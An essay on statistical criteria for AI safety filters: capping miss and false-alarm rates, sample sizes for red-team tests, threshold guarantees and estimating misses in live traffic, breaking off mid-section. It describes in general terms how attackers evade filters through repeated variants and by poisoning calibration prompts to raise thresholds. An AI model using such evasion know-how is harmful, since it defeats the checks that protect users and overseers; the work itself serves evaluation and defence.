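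Registration dates are also worth checking, because a registration is most convincing when it comes before any data. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, which tested a successor to IDx-DR, describes its outcomes and hypothesis tests as preregistered. The registration is dated 29 March 2023, nearly four weeks after enrolment opened and eight months before it ended. The delay probably did no harm.

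Approval also applies to a particular version. The FDA requires makers of retinal software like IDx-DR to have a protocol that specifies the size of technical change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Filter developers could adopt this practice directly, since an update to the guarded model can change a filter's error rates even when the filter is unchanged.

### What does not carry over to filters

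IDx-DR looks for signs of disease that doctors have known for over a century. Retinas do not change in response to the software, but people who want a harmful answer rewrite the prompts a filter blocks and share the versions that work. The harmful prompts a filter receives therefore depend partly on the filter itself, and a miss rate measured before launch can be accurate at launch but too low a month later.

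A patient with no or mild retinopathy should be examined again each year, so a case that the software misses this year may still be caught in time. With a safety filter, repetition instead helps the attacker, who can try many times and needs to succeed only once.

Medical researchers can also recruit patients from the clinics where a test will be used and give all of them the reference test. Everyone in ECLIPSE's main analysis had a colonoscopy, whatever their blood test result, so the researchers could count the cancers that Shield missed. A filter's developer rarely knows what is in the traffic the filter let through, and finding out is expensive when harmful cases are rare.

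For this reason developers usually take their harmful cases from red-teaming, but they cannot draw a random sample of future attackers the way a medical study can sample patients at a clinic. A confidence interval calculated from red-team prompts accounts for chance in which prompts the testers wrote, but not for attacks that none of them thought of.

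## How should the miss-rate limit and the threshold be set?

A limit on the miss rate should be paired with a limit on the share of benign items flagged, because a developer can meet any miss-rate limit by making the filter flag more. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested language models as content moderators on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B would meet a 10% limit on the miss rate, since it missed 8% of the harmful items, but it also flagged 85% of the benign ones. gpt-5.4-mini would fail the same limit because it missed 19% of the harmful items, even though it flagged only 10% of the benign ones.

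*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) compares filters for prompt injection, text that tries to override a model's instructions. On one public dataset, Prompt Guard missed 7% of attacks and PIGuard missed 8%. But Prompt Guard blocked 86% of benign prompts, while PIGuard blocked almost none.

The miss-rate limit can be paired with a maximum false-alarm rate or, if people have to read whatever the filter flags, a maximum number of flags per day.

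### Capping one error and minimising the other

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed the classic way to handle two kinds of error, for hypothesis tests, in 1928 and 1933. The tester caps one error rate and then picks the rule within that cap that has the lowest rate of the other error. By their lemma, the best rule under a cap on false alarms is to flag an item if it is at least k times as probable among harmful cases as among benign ones, where k is just large enough to keep false alarms within the cap. *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) applies the approach to classifiers that learn from data. Once a filter's scores rank items in roughly the right order, the developer only has to choose a threshold. If the cap on misses is 5%, the best threshold is the highest one at which the filter still catches 95% of harmful cases.

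Fields differ in which error they cap. Statisticians cap the chance of rejecting a true hypothesis. Provost and Fawcett cap false alarms when they state the rule in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, cap whichever error is worse, which in cancer diagnosis means telling a sick patient they are healthy. In work on AI filters, Jawad and colleagues cap missed attacks, whereas Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, cap the share of legitimate emails that a phishing filter flags. Capping false alarms has a practical advantage because a developer has millions of benign exchanges for setting the threshold but few harmful ones.

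*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that can cap either the miss rate or the false-alarm rate of a monitor that checks an answer while the model is still writing it. With false alarms capped, the monitor caught nearly all harmful outputs in one dataset but fewer than 80% in another, where the classifier behind it was less suited to the task. False alarms stayed within the cap in both cases, so the difference in detection could not be seen from the false-alarm rate.

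A tight cap on misses can also be expensive. Jawad and colleagues used a general-purpose language model as a filter and searched for instructions that would keep misses under a cap while blocking as few benign items as possible. These are their results for gpt-5.4-mini on attacks hidden in documents:

| Cap on misses | Measured miss rate | Benign items blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 22% |
| 20% | 14% | 15% |
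| 30% | 18% | 11% |

The search met all three caps, but few services could tolerate blocking 22% of harmless documents. The Neyman-Pearson rule finds the best filter under a cap, but that filter may still be unusable. If both error rates are capped, there may be no threshold that meets both caps.

One option is to let the filter leave some cases undecided. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) caps both error rates among the cases the classifier decides. A service can do the same by sending doubtful exchanges to a slower check. But a filter that rarely decides will make few errors, so the share of undecided cases needs a limit too.

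The threshold needs a safety margin, because a classifier that just meets the cap on the test data can still have a true error rate above it. Tong and colleagues set thresholds to just meet a 5% cap on 1,000 simulated datasets, and only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true error rate below 5%. The size of the margin depends on the number of test cases.

The margin lowers detection more when scores are coarse. Bista and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 for the probability that an email was phishing, and it returned only 11 distinct values. A threshold chosen to flag at most 1% of legitimate emails flagged 4.0% of them in the test. A more careful method, which ranks each email's score against those of 2,000 legitimate emails, reduced that rate to 0.8% and detection from 93.8% to 87.5%. For GPT-4o, which returned ten values, the careful method cut detection from 88.7% to 56.4%.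 It flagged only 0.1% of legitimate emails, far below the 1% allowed, because no available threshold came closer to that limit.

### Putting a price on each mistake

The rival approach looks for the threshold with the lowest expected loss, which weights the two error rates by cost and prevalence, as in Hand's argument against AUC. Let C_miss be the cost of a miss, C_alarm the cost of a false alarm and π the prevalence. Lowering the threshold a little catches more harmful cases and flags more benign ones. This is worth doing until the two effects cancel out, which happens where

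slope of the ROC curve = ((1 − π)/π) × (C_alarm/C_miss).

Provost and Fawcett give an example with five benign cases for every harmful one. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best operating point is where the ROC curve has a slope of 5, on the steep left-hand part where the threshold is high. If a miss is 25 times as bad as a false alarm, the best point is where the slope is 1/5, and the threshold there is much lower.

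Medicine has a version of this in which doctors, instead of specifying costs, decide how likely a disease must be before they should act, which they find easier. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two such probabilities. A doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower one, treat without testing above the higher one, and test only between them. Similarly, a second-stage filter is useful only for exchanges on which the first stage gives an uncertain result.

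Vickers and Elkin built on this idea in 2006 with decision curve analysis. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain the quantity it plots:

net benefit = D · π − f · (1 − π) · w,

where D is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate and w is the odds at the threshold probability. A doctor who would do a biopsy at a 10% risk of cancer is using odds of 1 to 9, and so treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

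In their example, 10% of the men have high-grade prostate cancer, and a test detects 40% of these cancers with a false-alarm rate of 10%. At a threshold probability of 10%, the test's net benefit is 0.04 − 0.09/9 = 0.03, equivalent to finding three cancers per 100 men without any unnecessary biopsies. Performing a biopsy on everyone or on no one has a net benefit of zero. But at a threshold probability of 2%, performing a biopsy on everyone has a net benefit of 0.082, compared with 0.038 for the test. A decision curve shows this comparison over a range of threshold probabilities, so readers who weigh the harms differently can each find the result that applies to them.

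Comparisons of filters can easily leave out two simple policies, flagging everything and flagging nothing. Hu finds that OLMo-2-7B has the lowest expected cost of the moderators compared when at most 5% of content is harmful. OLMo misses 54% of harmful items and flags 10% of benign ones. If 5% of content is harmful and a miss counts the same as a false flag, its expected cost is 0.12 per item, compared with 0.05 for flagging nothing. If misses count heavily enough for OLMo to have a lower expected cost than flagging nothing, Qwen2.5-32B, another model in the study, has a lower expected cost than OLMo, so on the published error rates OLMo is never the best choice.

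### Unknown costs or arbitrary caps

The case against using costs is that nobody knows them. Consider a service that handles 10 million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful, with a filter that follows the bell-curve model and has an AUC of 0.99. The best operating point depends on how bad a miss is:

| One miss is as bad as | Best false-alarm rate | Miss rate at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 false alarms | 0.1% | 40% |
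| 10,000 false alarms | 1% | 17% |
| 100,000 false alarms | 5% | 5% |
| 1,000,000 false alarms | 17% | 1% |

Reasonable people could disagree by a factor of 100 about how many refused chemistry questions are as bad as one answer that helps someone build a weapon. Changing that number by a factor of 100 could change the share of harmful exchanges the filter misses from 40% to 5%.

Uncertainty about prevalence has the same effect. If ten exchanges a day were harmful instead of 100, the best operating point for each cost would move up one row. Measuring prevalence is difficult because the labels contain errors too. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that if 0.1% of items break a rule and a labelling model wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, about half the apparent violations are mistakes. With the same labelling model, the service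 above would overestimate its prevalence about a hundredfold. It could correct for this only if it knew the labelling model's false-alarm rate very precisely.

*Imbalanced classification* (2020) adds that training a classifier to minimise costs gives no explicit control over either error rate. A cap on the miss rate controls that rate explicitly, and an outsider can check whether a filter meets it without agreeing with the developer about how harmful a miss is.

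A cap on the miss rate can be arbitrary. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) describes the usual 5% limit in hypothesis testing as a longstanding convention, and nothing about weapons or cyberattacks makes 5% the right limit for a filter. Every threshold, including one set by a cap, also implies a judgment about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. For the filter in the table, a 5% cap on misses makes sense only if one miss is about as bad as 100,000 false alarms.

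Some standard methods for setting a threshold imply how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, without stating it. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) sets one of its thresholds by maximising the Youden index, which is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. This picks the point where the ROC curve has a slope of 1. When one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, that choice treats a miss as 99,999 times as bad as a false alarm. The paper sets its other threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful item, so that the filter misses none of them. A single odd or mislabelled item can then determine the threshold, however many benign items the filter flags as a result.

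It is better to write the criterion as caps and then check the ratio they imply between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm. A developer can calculate this ratio and ask whether anyone would defend it. If a miss counts as only 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the caps are probably too loose for weapons and may be about right for insults.

### Ten million exchanges a day

Suppose the same service has a filter with a miss rate of 5%. It catches 95 of the 100 harmful exchanges each day and misses five. The false-alarm rate determines almost everything else:

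| False-alarm rate | Benign exchanges flagged per day | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.05% | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 0.001% | about 100 | 49% |

Catching every harmful exchange would barely help. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, the share of correct flags would rise from 1.9% to 2.0%.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects break-ins to computer networks. He imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. If the software caught every intrusion and had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit such a system's usefulness more than misses do,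 because a security officer who sees mostly false alarms soon learns to ignore every alarm.

His conclusion applies fully when people review the filter's flags, because they tire of false alarms. It applies less strongly when the filter blocks automatically. The chance that a harmless exchange gets blocked then matters more, and at a false-alarm rate of 0.05% that chance is 1 in 2,000. Users may well accept that, even though 98% of the blocks are mistakes.

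Measured by net benefit, the filter at 0.05% is better than no filter if catching one harmful exchange is worth more than avoiding about 53 false alarms. At 1%, the figure is about 1,050. Blocking every exchange would be better than using the 0.05% filter only if a miss were as bad as two million false alarms, and a developer who believes that should not run the service.

### What happens after a flag

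As with medical tests, the right limit on false alarms depends on what a flag leads to. Bista and colleagues use one score to choose among four actions and set a stricter limit for each stronger action. They allow at most 10% of legitimate emails to trigger analyst review or a stronger action, at most 1% to trigger specialist review or automatic blocking, and at most 0.5% to trigger automatic blocking. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* likewise allows more false alarms at the first stage because that stage only escalates exchanges.

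In a two-stage filter, the first stage can have a much higher false-alarm rate than the whole system, but it can't have a looser miss limit. Suppose the first stage catches 98% of harmful exchanges and escalates 5% of benign ones, about 500,000 a day. The second stage catches 97% of the harmful exchanges it receives and blocks 1% of the benign ones. Together they catch 0.98 × 0.97, or about 95%, of harmful exchanges and block about 5,000 benign ones a day. That is 0.05% of benign exchanges, a hundredth of the first stage's false-alarm rate. If the first stage missed 6% of harmful exchanges, even a perfect second stage could not bring the total miss rate down to 5%.

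The fixed capacity of human review provides a non-arbitrary limit. Provost and Fawcett treat this as a separate problem, in which the correct flags and false alarms together must not exceed the number of cases that staff can handle. If reviewers can read 500 exchanges a day and 95 of those are harmful, they can handle 405 false alarms, a rate of 0.004%. A filter with a false-alarm rate of 0.05% would send them about ten times as many exchanges as they can read, so the service needs a higher threshold for review or a way to choose which blocked exchanges people read.

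*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) studies when a moderation model should hand a decision to a person. If reviewers are always right, a case is worth escalating whenever the model's chance of being wrong exceeds the cost of a review divided by the cost of a wrong decision. The paper tests ratios from 0.4 to 0.9, which suit moderation where a mistake costs about 1.1 to 2.5 times as much as a review. For possible weapons work, the ratio would be tiny, so even a small chance of error would justify a review.

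### A limit for each kind of harm

An overall miss rate can hide a failure on one class of cases, as Shield's results showed. If 98 of the service's 100 harmful exchanges involve fraud and two involve biological weapons, a filter that catches 97 of the fraud cases and neither weapons case has a miss rate of 3%, below a 5% limit. Axelsson noted a similar gap in his own analysis, which treated all intrusions as one kind.

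Purpose-built filters often have blind spots like this. Google's ShieldGemma missed 50% of the harmful items in Hu's comparison. Its policy covers only four types of harm, and it missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, a dataset with 14 harm categories.

Each category of harm should have its own miss-rate limit, stricter for worse harms. It makes more sense to set a single false-alarm limit for all categories, because a user whose harmless question gets blocked doesn't care which category caused it. If ten categories each had a false-alarm limit of 0.05%, the service could block up to 0.5% of benign exchanges, or 50,000 a day.

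Separate limits also reduce the chance that a filter passes by luck, but they increase the chance that it fails by bad luck. A filter with a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent tests has about a 60% chance of passing them all. This is a reason to set separate limits for a few grave harms and group the rest.

A miss limit can apply to whole attacks as well as to single messages or conversations. Jawad and colleagues let an attacker send up to 100 variants of each attack and counted a miss if any got through. The filter's miss rate reached 80% within 40 tries when its instructions came from a standard optimiser. When the instructions were chosen under a 10% cap, the miss rate stayed at or below 7% after 100 tries, but the filter blocked 42% of benign items. A per-attack limit is closer to what a developer fears than a per-message limit, but it is much harder to meet at a tolerable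 false-alarm rate.

### A specimen criterion

Here is a complete criterion for the service with 10 million exchanges a day. The numbers are illustrative.

1. The criterion covers version 3.1 of the two-stage filter, guarding version 7 of the model, with an escalation threshold of 0.20 and a blocking threshold of 0.85. The developer chose both thresholds on other data before the test.
2. One case is one exchange, meaning a user's message and the model's answer. If the filter returns no score and the service delivers the answer, the exchange counts as unflagged.
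3. Red-teamers from outside the filter team supply the harmful cases, in two classes: biological or chemical weapons, and cyberattacks. Two specialists who can't see the filter's scores label every case, and a third settles disagreements.
4. The 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate must be at most 5% for weapons and at most 15% for cyberattacks. An exchange counts as caught only if the service blocks it.
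5. On a random sample of last month's real exchanges, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share blocked must be at most 0.05%, for both classes together.
6. The first stage must escalate at most 5% of that sample.
7. If the filter meets clauses 4 to 6, the developer may use it at these thresholds. If it fails any of them, the model does not launch with this filter. The developer may change the filter and test it again on new harmful cases.
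8. Approval ends after 90 days, or as soon as the developer changes the filter, a threshold or the guarded model.

Clause 5 counts every block as a false alarm, so the developer doesn't have to label the sample. Only about one real exchange in 100,000 is harmful, so this overstates the false-alarm rate by at most 0.001 percentage points. Clauses 4 and 5 use upper confidence limits, so the measured rates have to be lower than the numbers stated in those clauses.

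Before signing, the developer should also work out the effect of slightly lowering the blocking threshold. If this would catch one more harmful exchange a day and block 2,000 more benign ones, a developer who keeps the threshold at 0.85 is treating a miss as less than 2,000 times as bad as a false alarm. That would be easy to defend for insults, but for biological weapons the developer would probably have to lower the threshold or build a better filter.

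## How many test cases show that a miss rate is below its limit?

Under the specimen criterion, the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate for weapons must be at most 5%. Suppose the red-teamers supply 200 harmful cases and the filter misses four. The measured miss rate is 2%, but a worse filter could have got the same result by luck. The upper confidence limit is the true miss rate at which a filter would miss four or fewer of the 200 only 5% of the time. For k misses in n cases, it is the value of p that solves

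Σ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05, summing from j = 0 to k,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. Four misses in 200 give an upper limit of 4.5%, so the filter passes. With five misses the measured rate is only 2.5%, but the upper limit is 5.2% and the filter fails.

Clopper and Pearson published this method in 1934. Statisticians call the limit exact because its lowest probability of covering the true rate equals the stated confidence (Scholz, 2007). The usual bell-curve approximation is poor when there are few misses. With no misses, it gives an interval of zero width, which would mean the filter never misses. For small numbers of failures, the US standards agency NIST therefore gives exact intervals in its statistics handbook. Exact intervals are often wider than necessary, but *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes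 that some regulators insist on them.

### The rule of three

If the filter misses nothing, the sum has only one term:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought to doctors' attention in 1983. Solving the equation for n gives the smallest test that can show a miss rate to be below a limit:

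| Limit on the miss rate | Harmful cases, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 15% | 19 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Each tenfold cut in the limit requires about ten times as many cases. The table uses one-sided 95% confidence limits, which assign the whole 5% risk of error to underestimating the miss rate. A two-sided 95% interval assigns only 2.5% to that error, so meeting a 1% limit would take 368 cases without a miss instead of 299. A criterion should therefore specify which kind it uses.

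In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to keyhole surgery. They collected published series of appendix and gallbladder operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in one series and 12 in 100 in another.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes the same calculation for tests of AI models. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough to show that a failure rate is below 1%. But a model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 has a 59% chance of passing all 520.

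### The price of allowing no misses

The 299-case test protects well against bad filters, but it also rejects many good ones. A filter with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, passes with probability 0.995²⁹⁹, or 22%. To pass 95% of the time, a filter needs a true miss rate of about 0.017%, nearly sixty times lower than the limit.

A larger test that allows some misses is less likely to fail a filter whose true miss rate is below the limit than a smaller test that allows none. Each plan below has at most a 5% chance of passing a filter whose true miss rate is 1%.

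| Misses allowed | Harmful cases | Passes if true miss rate is 0.5% | Passes if it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 77% | over 99.9% |

A developer who expects a miss rate of about 0.1% could reasonably choose the 473-case plan. One who expects 0.5% needs well over a thousand cases and might do better to spend the money improving the filter.

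The tester has to choose the plan in advance. Suppose a filter misses one of 299 cases, and the tester then adds 174 more and applies the 473-case rule. Under this procedure, a filter with a true miss rate of exactly 1% has a 7.6% chance of passing, because it gets two opportunities. Repeated testing also raises the chance of passing. The specimen criterion lets a developer change a failed filter and try again on new cases, but if the changes leave the true miss rate at 1%, the chance of at least one pass in five attempts is about 22%. A criterion could limit the number of attempts or require higher confidence at each one.

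Comparing two filters takes even more data than testing one against a limit. Kaur calculates that if one system fails 1% of the time and another fails 0.5% of the time, a study needs about 3,679 prompts per system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

False alarms are much easier to test because the specimen criterion requires no labels for them. A developer can test the filter on a million exchanges, and it meets the 0.05% limit if it blocks no more than about 460.

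### Variants and wrong labels

The binomial formula assumes that each case is an independent draw. But red-teamers often write one prompt and then produce many variants of it, and a filter that misses one variant is likely to miss the others. If all the variants of a prompt succeed or fail together, 300 prompts made from 30 originals count as only 30 cases. If the filter misses none of them, the upper limit on its miss rate is then 9.5% instead of 1%. This concern is realistic because Tehabsim's team found families of disguised prompts of which a filter caught almost all or almost none.

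Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of variants in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives an effective sample size. With ten variants per group and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 300 prompts are worth about 158. Kaur warns against putting this number into the Clopper-Pearson formula, because the design effect describes the variance of an average and not the chance of zero misses. She recommends a model that represents the grouping directly, such as the beta-binomial, in which the miss rate varies from group to group.

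Based on the effective sample size, a filter with a true miss rate of 1% has a 20% chance of missing none of those 300 prompts. The beta-binomial model gives 12%, still more than double the intended 5%. Under that model, using 43 groups of ten prompts would reduce the chance to 5%.

Repeated answers to one prompt cause the same problem. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that the model gave an answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, so the exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% is for the share of prompts with at least one bad answer. Readers can't use the published figures to work out the share of answers that were bad, which matters more to users.

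Wrong labels matter more as the limit gets stricter. Suppose a tester collects 2,995 cases to test a 0.1% limit, but 1% of them, about 30, are actually benign. A perfect filter lets those through, and each counts as a miss, so its measured miss rate is 1%, ten times the limit. Rechecking only the apparent misses is the one-sided correction that the FDA advises against for medical tests. The labellers need to settle every label before the filter runs.

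Labelling errors can also hide misses. If a filter misses 11 of 1,000 harmful cases and the labellers wrongly discard ten of them as benign, the test contains one miss in 990 cases. The measured rate is 0.1%, but the true rate is 1.1%. The standards organisation ASTM's standard practice for upper confidence bounds accounts for misclassification only when its rate is well understood or known, and few filter developers know their labelling error rate to within 0.1%.

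### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

The discussion so far assumes that the developer fixed the threshold before the test. A threshold chosen from the test data needs a safety margin (see the previous section).

The Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm, by Tong and colleagues, calculates the margin needed. Applied to misses, it works as follows:

1. Set aside n harmful cases that played no part in training the filter, and sort them by score.
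2. Find the largest k for which a filter with a miss rate exactly at the limit would miss k or fewer of the n cases at most 5% of the time.
3. Use the score of the case ranked k + 1 from the bottom as the threshold, so that k cases fall below it.

With 500 cases and a 5% limit, k is 16, so the developer can leave at most 16 cases below the threshold, fewer than the 25 that would make the measured miss rate exactly 5%. The algorithm works with any filter that returns a score, whatever the distribution of the scores.

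With 299 cases and a 1% limit, k is zero, and the threshold is the lowest score of any harmful case. Let q be the score that 1% of all harmful cases fall below. The filter will miss more than 1% of future harmful cases only if the threshold is above q, which requires all 299 cases to have scored above q. The chance of that is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%.

This is the same calculation as in the zero-miss test, so the developer can set the threshold and obtain the guarantee from one set of cases. That works because n alone determines which score to use as the threshold. The guarantee fails if the developer tries several filters on the same cases and keeps the best, or moves the threshold after seeing how many false alarms it would cause.

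*Beyond Red-Teaming* sets its zero-miss threshold at the lowest score among the 100 known harmful cases in its test data. If those were a random sample of future cases and the filter had not trained on them, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate would be 3%, with a 37% chance that the true rate was above 1%.

If a developer sets the threshold at the lowest of 299 scores, the filter may also fail an independent test. If the tester uses 299 new cases and allows no misses, the filter has only a 50% chance of passing, because the lowest of the 598 scores is equally likely to be in either set. Setting the threshold at the lowest of 2,990 scores would raise that chance to 91% but cause more false alarms.

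Some harms are too rare to provide enough test cases for a low limit on the miss rate. Tong and colleagues tried the algorithm on historical data about mass killings, in which only 60 of 6,365 observations came before the start of one. Half of the 60 were needed to train the classifier, and the other 30 can't support a limit below 9.5% at 95% confidence. The researchers suggested 20% as a reasonable limit on missed killings, at 90% confidence, for users who could accept false alarms in up to 40% of the observations that didn't come before a killing.

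Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a method that needs fewer cases but makes a weaker promise. For a simple miss rate, it picks the highest threshold at which

(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit.

For a 1% limit, 99 harmful cases with no misses are enough. If the next harmful case comes from the same source as those 99, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so the chance that it scores lowest is 1 in 100. The filter would miss it only if it scored lowest, because the filter caught the other 99.

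Conformal risk control guarantees a limit on the average miss rate over all the sets of cases the developer might have drawn. A threshold based on one particular set of 99 cases has a 37% chance of giving a true miss rate above 1%. With 299 cases, the method allows two misses, and the chance is 42%. In one of the paper's experiments, a program marked growths in images of the gut, and the method had to keep the average share of missed pixels at or below 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average was 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have been above 10%.

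An average is a sensible target for a team that resets thresholds every week and cares about the long-run miss rate. The umbrella algorithm is better for deciding whether to accept one filter at one threshold, because its 95% confidence level applies to that threshold.

Both methods require future harmful cases to resemble the sample. *CRC-Screen* (2026) applies conformal risk control to screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences, and corrects for hazards from families absent from the calibration data. The correction depends on how much the scores of the new hazards differ from those of the old ones. The paper estimates this difference by comparing histograms, which it calls "a coarse but workable proxy". A filter's developer can't make even that comparison for attacks that nobody has written yet.

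Model updates also void the guarantee, because scores after an update may not resemble those before it. Shire and Kim point out that new scores from the updated model, on prompts drawn from the real user population, could restore the guarantee for false alarms. The developer also has to protect the prompts used to reset the threshold. In Shire and Kim's experiments, an attacker who replaced 1% of the 1,000 stored benign prompts with high-scoring harmful ones reduced detection to between 0.6% and 1.7%. The developer wanted to flag 1% of the stored prompts, and the planted prompts made up that 1%, which pushed the threshold above the scores of almost all harmful prompts.

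### Confidence intervals for AUC

AUC has sampling error too. The standard method for estimating it comes from a 1988 paper by Elizabeth DeLong and colleagues. For each harmful case, the tester finds the share of benign cases that it outscores. For each benign case, the tester finds the share of harmful cases that outscore it. If these shares have variances of s₁² over the m harmful cases and s₂² over the n benign ones, then

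variance of AUC ≈ s₁²/m + s₂²/n.

For the ten prompts in the first section, both variances are 0.032 and the standard error is 0.11. The 95% interval around the AUC of 0.88 runs from 0.66 to 1.10, which extends past the maximum possible AUC of 1. Ten prompts are too few to estimate the AUC precisely.

Estimating AUC to a given precision usually takes fewer cases than estimating a miss rate, because every case contributes to many pairs. Suppose a filter that follows the bell-curve model has an AUC of 0.95 and is tested on 100 harmful and 100 benign cases. The interval for AUC is roughly 0.92 to 0.98. At a threshold that gives 1% false alarms, the filter misses half of the harmful cases, and the interval for that miss rate is about 40% to 60%.

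The AUC has the narrower interval, but it leaves more doubt about the detection rate of the filter in use than counting misses at the threshold does. On the bell-curve model, an AUC of 0.92 corresponds to a detection rate of 37% at 1% false alarms, and an AUC of 0.98 to 72%. Converting the AUC to a detection rate this way also assumes that the model fits.

DeLong's formula also fails for the best filters. If every harmful case in the test outscores every benign one, both variances are zero and the interval runs from 1 to 1, however few cases there are. When a test at a fixed threshold finds no misses, the rule of three still gives an upper bound on the miss rate.

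### Misses in live traffic

A test before launch uses cases that someone collected. After launch, the developer wants to know how many real harmful exchanges the filter misses, but these look like the other exchanges it passes.

The service in the previous section handles 10 million exchanges a day and misses five harmful ones. If its staff label 100,000 unflagged exchanges chosen at random, they will find 0.05 misses on average, so 95% of the time they will find none. Labelling them would take one person more than 40 weeks at a minute each. By the rule of three, finding none is compatible with up to 300 misses a day. Since the filter catches 95 harmful exchanges a day, the miss rate could be as high as 76%.

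Calculating the miss rate only from the exchanges that people have checked would be a mistake. Staff who review every flagged exchange and 1% of the others will find the 95 harmful exchanges that the filter caught and almost certainly none that it missed, so the filter will appear to detect everything. Medical statisticians call this partial verification bias. It arises when doctors give the definitive test mostly to patients who have already tested positive. To avoid this bias, the trial of the Shield blood test gave everyone a colonoscopy.

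The standard correction multiplies each miss by the number of unflagged exchanges it stands for, here 100. The resulting estimate is right on average but useless in any single case. Usually the staff find no misses and estimate a miss rate of zero. About one time in twenty, they find one miss and estimate that there were 100, which gives a miss rate of 51%.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) studied this problem for social media in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish accuracy indicators for their automated moderation. The researchers argue that these indicators should be precision and recall. They built a filter from ten keywords and ran it on 1.7 million comments, of which 5.9% were toxic. It caught 33% of the toxic comments.

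Of the comments that this filter let through, 4.1% were toxic. Wei and colleagues call this the false negative rate, but that term usually means the miss rate, which was 67%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) uses the term the same way. Its researchers labelled 400 Reddit comments that had scored below their threshold, found that 1.25% broke a rule, and included this in their confidence intervals. If harmful items are rare, they can make up a small share of unflagged traffic even when the miss rate is very high.

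To reduce the labelling, Wei and colleagues recommend stratified sampling. A second classifier scores all the unflagged items, and the tester sorts them into bins with equal numbers of items. People label a small pilot sample from every bin, and then label more from the bins where the pilot suggests the answer is least certain. The overall estimate is

share of harmful items = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + …,

where W₁ is the first bin's share of the unflagged traffic and p₁ is the share of harmful items in the sample from that bin. A poor second classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, because people still decide every label. In the simulations, the best set-up needed about half as many labels as simple random sampling. The worst ones saved nothing, partly because too many bins used up the labels on pilot samples.

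Halving the labeling work is valuable when 4.1% of unflagged items are harmful. Estimating that share to within a fifth of its value takes about 2,250 random labels. For a rate of five misses in 10 million exchanges, the same formula gives 192 million labels, or 19 days of the service's entire traffic.

Stratification can help the service more if the misses are concentrated among high-scoring exchanges. Suppose four of the five score in the top 0.1% of unflagged exchanges. The staff can find those four by labeling all 10,000 exchanges in that group, then spend the remaining 90,000 labels on the rest. They then know that the filter misses at least four exchanges a day, which random sampling would almost never have revealed. But even if they find no misses in the other 90,000, the lower-scoring exchanges could still contain up to about 330 more a day. Sampling by score can therefore reveal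 a bad filter with fairly few labels, but showing that a filter is good still requires people to label millions of exchanges that look harmless.

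## What criteria do AI developers publish for their filters?

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish error rates at a fixed setting for the filters on their strongest models, instead of relying on AUC. OpenAI reports how many harmful cases its filters catch, but not the matching false-alarm rate. Anthropic reports how much ordinary traffic its filters block, and judges misses mainly by how often red-teamers break through. Both companies describe their standard for release in words rather than numbers, so outsiders can't check whether a published figure met it.

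### OpenAI's detection rates

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models that the company released in July 2026, two months before GPT-6 Astra. The filters have the same two stages as Astra's. OpenAI reports what share of harmful test cases the two stages caught together:

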